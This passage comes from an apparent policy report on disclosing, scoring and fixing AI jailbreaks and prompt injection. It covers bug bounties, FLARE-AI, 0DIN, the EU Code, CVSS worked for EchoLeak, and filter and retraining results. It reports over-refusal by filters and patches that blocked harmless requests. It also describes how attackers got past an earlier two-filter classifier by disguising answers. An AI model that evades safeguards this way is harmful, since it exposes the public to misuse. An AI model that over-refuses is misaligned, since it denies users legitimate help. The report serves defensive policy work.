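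Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but could not describe the method that produced it. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which a bounty would not speed up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since a model that quickly blocks one class may still be vulnerable to another.

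The complaint is too broad in Anthropic's case, because the company's public form accepts reports of universal biological jailbreaks from anyone. But the form's page promises no reply, payment or legal protection, and chemical, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks are outside the form's stated scope.

Developers have a strong case for secrecy while a jailbreak still works, because anyone who reads a published method can use it immediately, without the skill needed to discover it. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks, a public technique gets the highest mark for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay private. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

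It is harder to decide what should remain secret after a fix. A developer can reasonably worry that a small variation will get round the fix, or that the same method still works on another company's model. The second worry is also a reason to tell the other company, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the bounty agreements allow that. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, with exceptions that let them inform governments and other affected developers. This would keep usable details from attackers while letting outsiders see how often safeguards fail.

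Anthropic's hacking channel already comes close to this proposal. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the channel differs from Anthropic's biology bounty because of outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. The kind of harm might also partly explain the difference, since software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can protect people from a pathogen in the same way.

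Secrecy also does harm if it drives researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one forum user who was interested in this kind of work but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask", though a few forum comments are not enough to estimate how many capable people have stayed out. An earlier Anthropic challenge drew on a larger pool of testers, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, only one of which passed every level with a universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks are that rare, a developer that turns away a few hundred people may well lose someone who would have found one.

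Developers may also discourage reports out of self-interest. A written warning about a dangerous jailbreak could later help someone sue the developer for negligence, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this possibility and cite legal scholars who have warned about it since 2024. They have no evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a shortage of staff to handle reports.

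### When one weakness affects several developers

A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models currently has to tell each company separately. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do this and promises never to restrict them from reporting to others. The researcher must find four channels, fill in four forms and deal with four sets of rules. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness.

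Developers who learn of a weakness at the same time may not disclose it together. In late July 2026, Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed them separately, with Google last.

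FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool by Longpre and colleagues, addresses the delivery problem. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A report goes through the following steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
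2. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and takes the report no further, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
3. Otherwise the tool asks only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.
4. The tool produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
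5. The reporter downloads the file or sends it to chosen developers, government agencies and public databases. If the report names a model, the tool suggests the organisations concerned.

FLARE-AI does not store reports unless asked to, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed weaknesses. The recipients of its reports include CERT's coordination centre, which has helped software companies coordinate fixes since 1988.

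There is little evidence so far on how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then corrected. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up their handling to future research. The tool also cannot make a developer respond, so a FLARE-AI report sent to the same inbox as Barton-Cooper's email might also have gone unanswered.

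0DIN, an intermediary owned by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, pays researchers for vulnerabilities in many companies' AI models and coordinates their disclosure. It also scores jailbreaks and offers defenders a feed of new threats. Of the 31 disclosures in its public index, 29 concern more than one model, which suggests that a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

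The index does not count the reports that 0DIN keeps private, but 0DIN's own tests give a rough idea of how many there are. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. If each entry in the index is a single jailbreak, 0DIN must know of about 100 or more that it does not list.

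The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic's safeguards improved considerably. But 11 old methods still worked on a new model, which supports the developers' worry about publishing methods they have already dealt with elsewhere. The result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, because a jailbreak can work without being universal. 0DIN also sells security products to companies that fear such attacks, so it has some interest in a high count.

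Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central clearinghouse that would go further than either project. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish and collect a reward from a fund that all the developers paid into. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix the problem. Its main weakness is that developers would have to fund a body that could embarrass them.

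The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered a private agreement for developers to share information about weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders currently cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

### What the Code guarantees

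Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code limits how long a developer can hold back publication, which the policies above do not. It also forbids signatories to retaliate against independent external evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing the evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. The European Commission's text makes this protection depend on five conditions. Evaluators must:

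- not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it;
- not deliberately access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- not deliberately do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public;
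- not use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or others, although disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed beforehand does not count as a threat;
- follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Most of the Code's conditions resemble those in Anthropic's safe harbour, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, while a regulator could also check whether the Code's conditions were met. The third condition could cause problems in biological testing, because an evaluator who jailbreaks a model may obtain dangerous instructions, and the signatory could argue that obtaining or storing them was itself a significant risk.

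Under the fifth condition, a signatory's public procedure must state that the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) from the day it learns of the findings, whether or not it replies. If this rule had applied to Barton-Cooper's email to xAI, the period would have ended by mid-December 2025 at the latest, even if no one at the company had read the body of the email.

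A signatory can take longer if "exceptionally necessary", for example if disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that still works would almost certainly qualify. The limit is therefore weakest for the most dangerous findings, which is defensible while the danger lasts. But the Code sets no maximum extension and does not require anyone else to agree that the extension is necessary. A developer that is slow to fix a severe jailbreak could keep it secret on the grounds that it still works.

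The Code's ban on retaliation probably doesn't cover an uninvited researcher. The researcher may well meet the Code's definition of "independent external", which means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control. However, the measure first requires signatories to give evaluators access and to publish criteria for assessing their applications, and only then forbids retaliation against "the independent external evaluators". That phrase most naturally refers to people who applied and got access. A researcher could reply that, by its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that punishing someone for reporting a dangerous jailbreak defeats that purpose. Relying on this argument would be unwise before a regulator or court has accepted it.

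Members of the private bounties have a better claim to count as evaluators, because they apply, get free access and test the model much as evaluators do. If they do count, a permanent ban on discussing jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed is hard to reconcile with a limit of 30 business days. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code. They could answer that a bounty is a separate monitoring method, which the Code lists only as an example, and that evaluators under Measure 3.5 have different terms.

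Uninvited researchers could still benefit indirectly. The procedure that contains the 30-day limit has to be public, and a signatory could apply it to everyone who reports a weakness. Anthropic's two public security policies contain no such limit, and they exclude jailbreaks.

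## How severity is judged

After confirming a report, a developer decides how serious the weakness is, which affects how soon engineers work on it and often how much the finder earns. For conventional software, developers can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgements into a score from 0 to 10. CVSS works acceptably for a prompt injection that leaks a company's files, but it does not work for jailbreaks, and there is no agreed replacement yet.

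### The standard score

FIRST, an American non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The newest version, 4.0, replaces the earlier formula with a lookup table, but most published scores still use version 3, according to Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?*. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines the formula's eight inputs. An analyst chooses a value for each input, and most values stand for a fixed number.

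| Input | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
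| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness of data, or service the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each) |

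The first four inputs give a figure for how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three give a figure for the damage:

Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × Loss. If it has changed, Impact = 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)^15.

When Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise the analyst adds Impact to Exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

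The formula's constants come from expert opinion. A FIRST committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced the sorting, accepting errors of up to half a point. Mell, Spring and colleagues note in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that people have questioned the equation because it has unintuitive features, presumably including the fifteenth power, that the specification does not justify.

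### Scoring EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw that let an unauthorised outsider obtain information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Microsoft published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The official record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists Microsoft's severity ratings as a string of abbreviations called a vector. Microsoft rated the attack as one that anyone on the internet could carry out (AV:N) easily (AC:L), without an account (PR:N) or the victim's help (UI:N). It rated the harm as extending to resources under a different security authority (S:C), with a high loss of confidentiality (C:H), a low loss of integrity (I:L) and no loss of availability (A:N).

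The published score follows in four steps:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
2. Loss = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568.
3. Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717.
4. Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3, or critical.

The US standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, scored the same flaw at 7.5, or high. Its analysts judged that the scope had not changed and that the flaw did not affect integrity. Changing only the scope in Microsoft's vector lowers the score to 8.2, and changing only the integrity value lowers it to 8.6.

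Scope is hard to judge for an assistant like Copilot, which is built to read material stored elsewhere. Analysts may disagree about whether the assistant and the user's files form a single protected area or have a boundary between them. In CVSS 4.0, analysts no longer judge scope and instead rate the damage to the compromised system and to other systems separately.

Whether prompt injection requires user interaction is also debatable. An email agent may read a hostile message only after its user asks for a summary, and FIRST counts a user starting a process as interaction. If Microsoft had rated user interaction as "required" for EchoLeak, the score would have fallen to 8.2.

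The official description of EchoLeak is one sentence long, which gives outside analysts little information. When a vendor withholds details, NIST's analysts assume the worst, and they give a vulnerability with no details at all a 10, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. However, NIST scored EchoLeak lower than the vendor did. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which uses a separate decision method, first recorded the flaw's technical impact as "partial" and changed it to "total" three days later, as the history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows.

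Disagreement of this kind is common. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 09/13/2025* (2025) compares the agency's scoring choices with Microsoft's on 40 vulnerabilities. They agreed on 262 of 320 values (81.9%) and differed on about one and a half values per vulnerability. Two differences can move a score by nearly two points, as happened with EchoLeak. The comparison is not specific to AI products, so it does not show whether AI flaws are harder to score than others.

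### What the score leaves out

A CVSS score describes how bad a successful attack would be for the system attacked, and NIST warns that it is "not a measure of risk". FIRST explicitly leaves out the number of customers affected, the money lost, any threat to life or property, and public opinion. A company can consider these separately from the score when it decides what to fix first.

The base score also stays the same over time. Analysts can multiply it by optional factors for whether exploit code exists, whether there is a fix and how certain the report is. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak gives factors of 0.91 because no exploit code was available, 0.95 because there was an official fix, and 1 because the flaw was confirmed. The resulting score is 8.04, rounded up to 8.1. The fix lowers the score by only 5%, even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install.

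A separate measure, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. GCVE listed EchoLeak's chance as 7.2% in November 2026, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities. The chance for CVE-2025-53787, a later Copilot flaw that also disclosed information, was about 0.7% in August 2026, according to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025). That flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as high, but Microsoft labels it "critical", so its place in a customer's queue depends on whether the customer sorts by score or by Microsoft's label.

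### Why a jailbreak scores zero

A jailbreak does not steal files, alter records or crash a server, so an analyst who follows the definitions must enter "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. With no loss in any of the three, the base score is zero, however easily the jailbreak works.

CVSS measures damage to computer systems, but the damage from a jailbreak depends on what information the model can provide and what someone does with it. An analyst could still score a jailbreak by stretching the definitions, since FIRST's description of a high integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection" and a jailbreak removes a protection. If the attacker needs only an ordinary account and the scope is unchanged, this reading gives a score of 6.5. A jailbreak that only makes the chatbot swear would get the same score, because it also removes a protection. The score would also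 stay the same if the developer released a model that could provide more dangerous information and the same jailbreak worked on it, even though the danger would be greater.

CVSS also handles reliability crudely. Attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high otherwise. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time and one that works 40% of the time would probably both be rated high, though the first takes 20 times as many attempts on average.

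### Scales made for AI

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has built a scale for AI agents on top of CVSS. Version 0.8, from 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do. The analyst scores ten factors at 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present:

- acting without human approval;
- control of outside tools;
- taking direction in ordinary language;
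- using information about its surroundings;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- reasoning that people cannot inspect;
- memory that lasts between sessions;
- taking on different identities or permissions;
- working with other agents;
- changing its own instructions, tools or code.

The formulas are:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (total of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Score = (CVSS + Uplift) × mitigation factor

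The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this 2.1, or low. The ten factors total 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1, or high. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in such cases, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

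OWASP's uplift for agents makes sense, because an agent that can send emails and run code turns small flaws into large ones. But it pushes almost every score towards the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed weak defences, but a developer with 50 reports needs a scale that separates the more serious flaws from the less serious. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet the final score can fall below it, because the mitigation factor multiplies the sum of the CVSS score and the uplift. With strong defences, the factor is 0.67, which can bring a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 down to about 6.5. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and intends to adjust it using evidence from real deployments.

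OWASP's method needs a CVSS 4.0 score, which EchoLeak's official record still lacked in November 2026. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed that score as pending. The method also does not distinguish jailbreaks by the harm they enable. If the CVSS score is zero and a plain chatbot's factors total 2.5, a jailbreak scores 2.4 whether it unlocks insults or instructions for a nerve agent.

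0DIN, the Mozilla-owned intermediary that buys jailbreaks from researchers, starts from the jailbreak instead. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents its framework as an equivalent of CVSS for jailbreaks. The score runs from 0 to 10 and has four parts, each a fraction between 0 and 1, which 0DIN weights as follows:

| Part | How 0DIN measures it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Share of tested companies whose models are affected (at most five count) | 25% |
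| Models | Share of tested models affected (at most ten count) | 15% |
| Retargetability | Share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, or 0 if it works on only one | 30% |
| Fidelity | Average quality of the forbidden answers, out of 100 | 30% |

0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists the seven tests that the fidelity marks come from. Two cover illegal drugs, two chemical and biological weapons, one misuse of gene editing, and two copyright, including whether the model will reproduce Harry Potter. Each test measures how much forbidden content the model produces.

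0DIN's formula is much closer to what matters in a jailbreak, but it has no term for how dangerous the subject is. Suppose 0DIN tests ten models from five companies. A jailbreak that gets complete anthrax instructions from one model, and works on no other, scores 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.65. A jailbreak that gets only novels, but works perfectly on all ten models, scores 7. A developer that fixed the higher-scoring jailbreak first would be making a serious mistake. The formula suits an intermediary that wants to know how many companies to warn, and 0DIN publishes a separate Social Impact Score for harm to society. Academics who advised Longpre and colleagues on their reporting tool also wanted separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

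Neither OWASP's formula nor 0DIN's has a separate term for the skill an attacker needs or the attack's reliability, but other organisations measure these in different ways. OpenAI's safety bounty sets a 50% success threshold for prompt injection, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks used for hacking considers how easily attackers can obtain the technique, and the UK's AI Security Institute counts the hours its experts need. A developer could combine such measures with an estimate of the harm, but would still have to decide how to weigh an easy, mildly harmful jailbreak against a difficult, catastrophic one.

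All of these measures depend on judging whether a given answer really helps an attacker, which people and programs often get wrong. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, call this an unresolved problem. They find that existing methods produce inconsistent results that do not match human judgement, because they rely on poor stand-ins for success or on a single overall impression. They propose breaking the judgement into smaller parts. Until developers settle on a method, one company may report a score of 80 out of 100 where another would report 40.

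### Which flaws get a CVE identifier

CVSS gives jailbreaks a score of zero, and the CVE catalogue excludes them, because they do not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST confirms that a weakness with no such effect should not have a CVE record. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, qualified for a record because it disclosed information. Microsoft could register it even though Copilot is an online service, and the record carries a tag for services that only the vendor hosts.

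Whether a flaw can have an identifier therefore depends on the effect of the attack rather than the technique. For example, a flaw can have one if hidden text makes an assistant send out a customer's invoices, but probably can't if similar text makes a chatbot describe how to produce a nerve agent, even though the second outcome is far worse.

Cattell and colleagues are among those who want a broader catalogue that would record any "flaw", a term that Longpre and colleagues link to the breach of an explicit or implicit policy. Shared identifiers would let developers and researchers confirm that they are discussing the same jailbreak, which is hard while each company files reports under its own system. 0DIN's public index partly meets this need by naming jailbreaks after their tactics, but a company that sells security products runs the index and decides what to include.

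However, there are good reasons to keep the CVE catalogue narrow. Its main users are IT staff who want to know whether they have installed a faulty product and which version fixes it. They could not use this information for a jailbreak of a hosted model. The broader definition would also make a vulnerability depend on each developer's policy, whereas a leaked password is a security failure under any policy. If one company forbids its model to write erotica and another allows it, the same output would count as a vulnerability only in the first company's model.

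A separate public catalogue of jailbreaks, in a format compatible with CVE, would meet most of the need without confusing CVE's existing users. It would also avoid forcing AI flaws into categories written for ordinary code. Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under "command injection" and later moved it to a broader category, for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in text it passes on. But the hidden instructions in a prompt injection may be ordinary sentences that contain no special elements.

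### Estimating risk under the Code

Measure 3.4 of the EU's Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk that a model poses, such as its use in a biological attack. The Code does not ask them to score individual vulnerabilities. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must take account of their own risk analysis and of information about serious incidents. They can express the estimate in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The Code's examples range from a label such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

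A signatory has to estimate how much a weakness changes the chance of a disaster. A CVSS score cannot serve as this estimate because it leaves out probability and harm to people. Suppose ten groups a year try to use a model to build a biological weapon, and working safeguards leave each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If a jailbreak raises each group's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 10%. In this framework, the severity of the jailbreak is the difference of about nine percentage points, multiplied by the harm an attack would do.

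All the inputs to this calculation are invented, and a real developer would also have to guess most of them. It cannot observe how many groups are trying, and it has few past cases for estimating how much a model's help matters. A label such as "moderate" avoids false precision but makes the estimate harder to check. Since each signatory chooses its own format, the AI Office may receive "moderate" from one company and "1–3%" from another for similar models, with no common scale for comparing them.

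Individual weaknesses still affect whether a signatory judges a risk acceptable under Measure 4.1. The signatory must leave a safety margin in case people circumvent its safeguards, and a newly discovered jailbreak can use up that margin before anyone misuses it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must restrict or withdraw the model, strengthen its safeguards, or both, and then reassess the risk.

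## How weaknesses are fixed, and why some cannot be

Once a developer decides that a weakness matters, it can block the people or features involved, change the model's instructions or permissions, update a filter, retrain the model, or withdraw it. The quickest fixes take minutes but usually stop only one attacker or one method of attack. Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer and can damage unrelated behaviour. Developers can use a quick fix to contain the problem while they prepare a slower one.

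The speeds below are rough. Withdrawal comes last because of its cost, although a developer can do it within hours.

| Fix | Speed | Main cost | What it leaves open | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or feature | Minutes to hours | Wrongly banned users, or a feature that nobody can use | New accounts, and other people who know the method | Confirm that the account or feature no longer works |
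| Change the model's instructions | Hours | Odd behaviour in unrelated conversations | Wordings that get the model to disregard them | Repeat the attack many times, alongside ordinary tasks |
| Restrict an agent's permissions | Hours to days | A less useful agent | Harm through actions the agent may still take | Assume the attacker controls the model, then try the forbidden action |
| Update a filter | Days to weeks | Wrongly blocked requests, extra computing | Attacks that look harmless to the filter | Try variations of the attack, and run the filter on real traffic |
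| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | Computing, staff time, side effects | Unfamiliar attacks | Test reworded attacks, similar harmless requests and general ability |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every user loses it | Copies outside the developer's control | Confirm that no service still offers it |

### Quick fixes

Blocking an account works well when an attack depends on one person's persistence. Someone who needs hundreds of attempts to develop a jailbreak will probably trigger the developer's monitoring many times. Blocking does little once the method is circulating, because the next user may need only one attempt. The developer can also switch off the feature being attacked, which stops every attacker but takes the feature away from honest users too. For example, if hidden text on web pages is hijacking an agent, the developer can turn off browsing until it has a better fix.

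Developers can also add a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This needs no training, but the model reads the warning as text alongside the attacker's text and may still follow the attacker's instructions. Changing the model's permissions is more reliable because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. Engineers can patch bugs in the developer's servers as they would in any other software.

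### Filters

A filter is the most practical fix for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because engineers can update it without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Engineers can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating more examples.

Developers can also build a fix from examples of an attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers took a few examples of a new jailbreak, generated many similar ones and retrained a filter on them. This substantially reduced the success of both the jailbreaks it was trained on and others, with a modest rise in wrongly refused requests. The result supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

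The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). An earlier design used one filter to read requests and another to read answers. Attackers got past it by disguising answers so that they made sense only alongside the request. The team replaced the two filters with one that reads requests and answers together, which was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

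To reduce the computation needed, the team added a simple first check. In the final version, this is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the protected model already produces. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. Paid testers attacked each version. The team counted a flaw as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

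| Version | Attack attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost against earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

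The saving in computing is large and easy to measure. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last rate is based on a single flaw. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns. No tester in the paid programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the final version or the one before it. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-filter version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

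The 0.05% refusal rate is a much smaller improvement over the team's own rebuilt copy of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of real requests, than over the original system, which refused 0.38%.

Before relying on the final version of the filter, Anthropic ran it for a month in "shadow" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. This is a good way to find wrongful refusals before users do. It cannot find implementation bugs that appear only when the filter is live, and Cunningham and colleagues report that such bugs can themselves act as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole system end to end and continuing to pay people to attack it, because automated tests alone can lead developers to tune a filter to a narrow set of cases.

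### The price of wrongly blocked requests

Suppose a model receives 100 million harmless requests a day and 1,000 real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests and catches 99% of the dangerous ones would block 100,000 harmless requests and 990 dangerous ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. A developer that automatically banned everyone the filter flagged would mostly ban innocent people.

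A looser filter would stop fewer harmless requests and miss more dangerous ones. Anthropic sets its hacking filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This safety margin is meant to ensure that a minor jailbreak unlocks only material within it. Claude Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and users soon complained about refusals of innocuous prompts. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Anthropic had warned the filters would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

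That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. Fable 5's filters also cover hacking, where a dangerous request can look much like routine programming. Still, the figure suggests that the low refusal rates of weapons filters will not carry over to every subject.

Developers can later restore some of the lost usefulness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In the two months between the launch and the update, people asking about lab results or symptoms had often got the weaker model unnecessarily.

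### Retraining and its side effects

Retraining changes what the model itself does, so it can still help when an attacker gets past the filter. Engineers don't have to adjust every weight. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests an add-on with few parameters, which takes little compute to train. Three known types of jailbreak worked on all 100 forbidden requests in the sample before the patch and on none afterwards.

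Even for those three types, 100 attempts without a successful attack are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%, and they provide little evidence about new kinds of attack.

A patch can also break things that used to work. Regression testing checks for this by repeating a set of tests after a change. For language models, developers often use a broad exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that such an exam can miss serious damage.

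Researchers collected 400 harmful requests that eight openly available models had answered, and tested four repair methods on four of the models. The methods adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each request, the researchers generated 19 harmful variations, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests had the same structure as the original, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context.

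On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a method called CAST raised refusals of the harmful requests and their variations from 31.2% to 81.5%. It also cut the share of similar but harmless requests that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. A developer who checked only the MMLU score could miss this loss, because that score fell by just 0.07 points. In the worst case, a cruder method cut the share of harmless requests that Google's Gemma 4B answered from 98.8% to 28.4%.

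By contrast, a method called AlphaSteer raised a small Qwen model's refusals of harmful requests from 40.1% to 92.5% and reduced its answers to similar harmless requests only from 98.6% to 94.2%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by nearly five points. A developer therefore needs to test both similar harmless requests and general ability, and to try reworded attacks to see whether the patch blocks more than the exact prompt in the report. These results come from small models and one family of methods, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to retraining by large developers.

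### Withdrawing a model

The clearest recent case of withdrawal is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

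During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also admitted that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

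When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This makes a mistaken block less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's automated attacker had beaten Opus 4.8's safeguards far more often than Fable 5's, so the arrangement relies on Opus 4.8 being less capable.

The withdrawal stopped millions of possible harmless uses to prevent an attack that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could already assist. Whether it was proportionate depends on how much one trusts that account. The 19 days are a useful guide to how long a filter repair can take when a company has strong reasons to hurry.

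### Containing prompt injection

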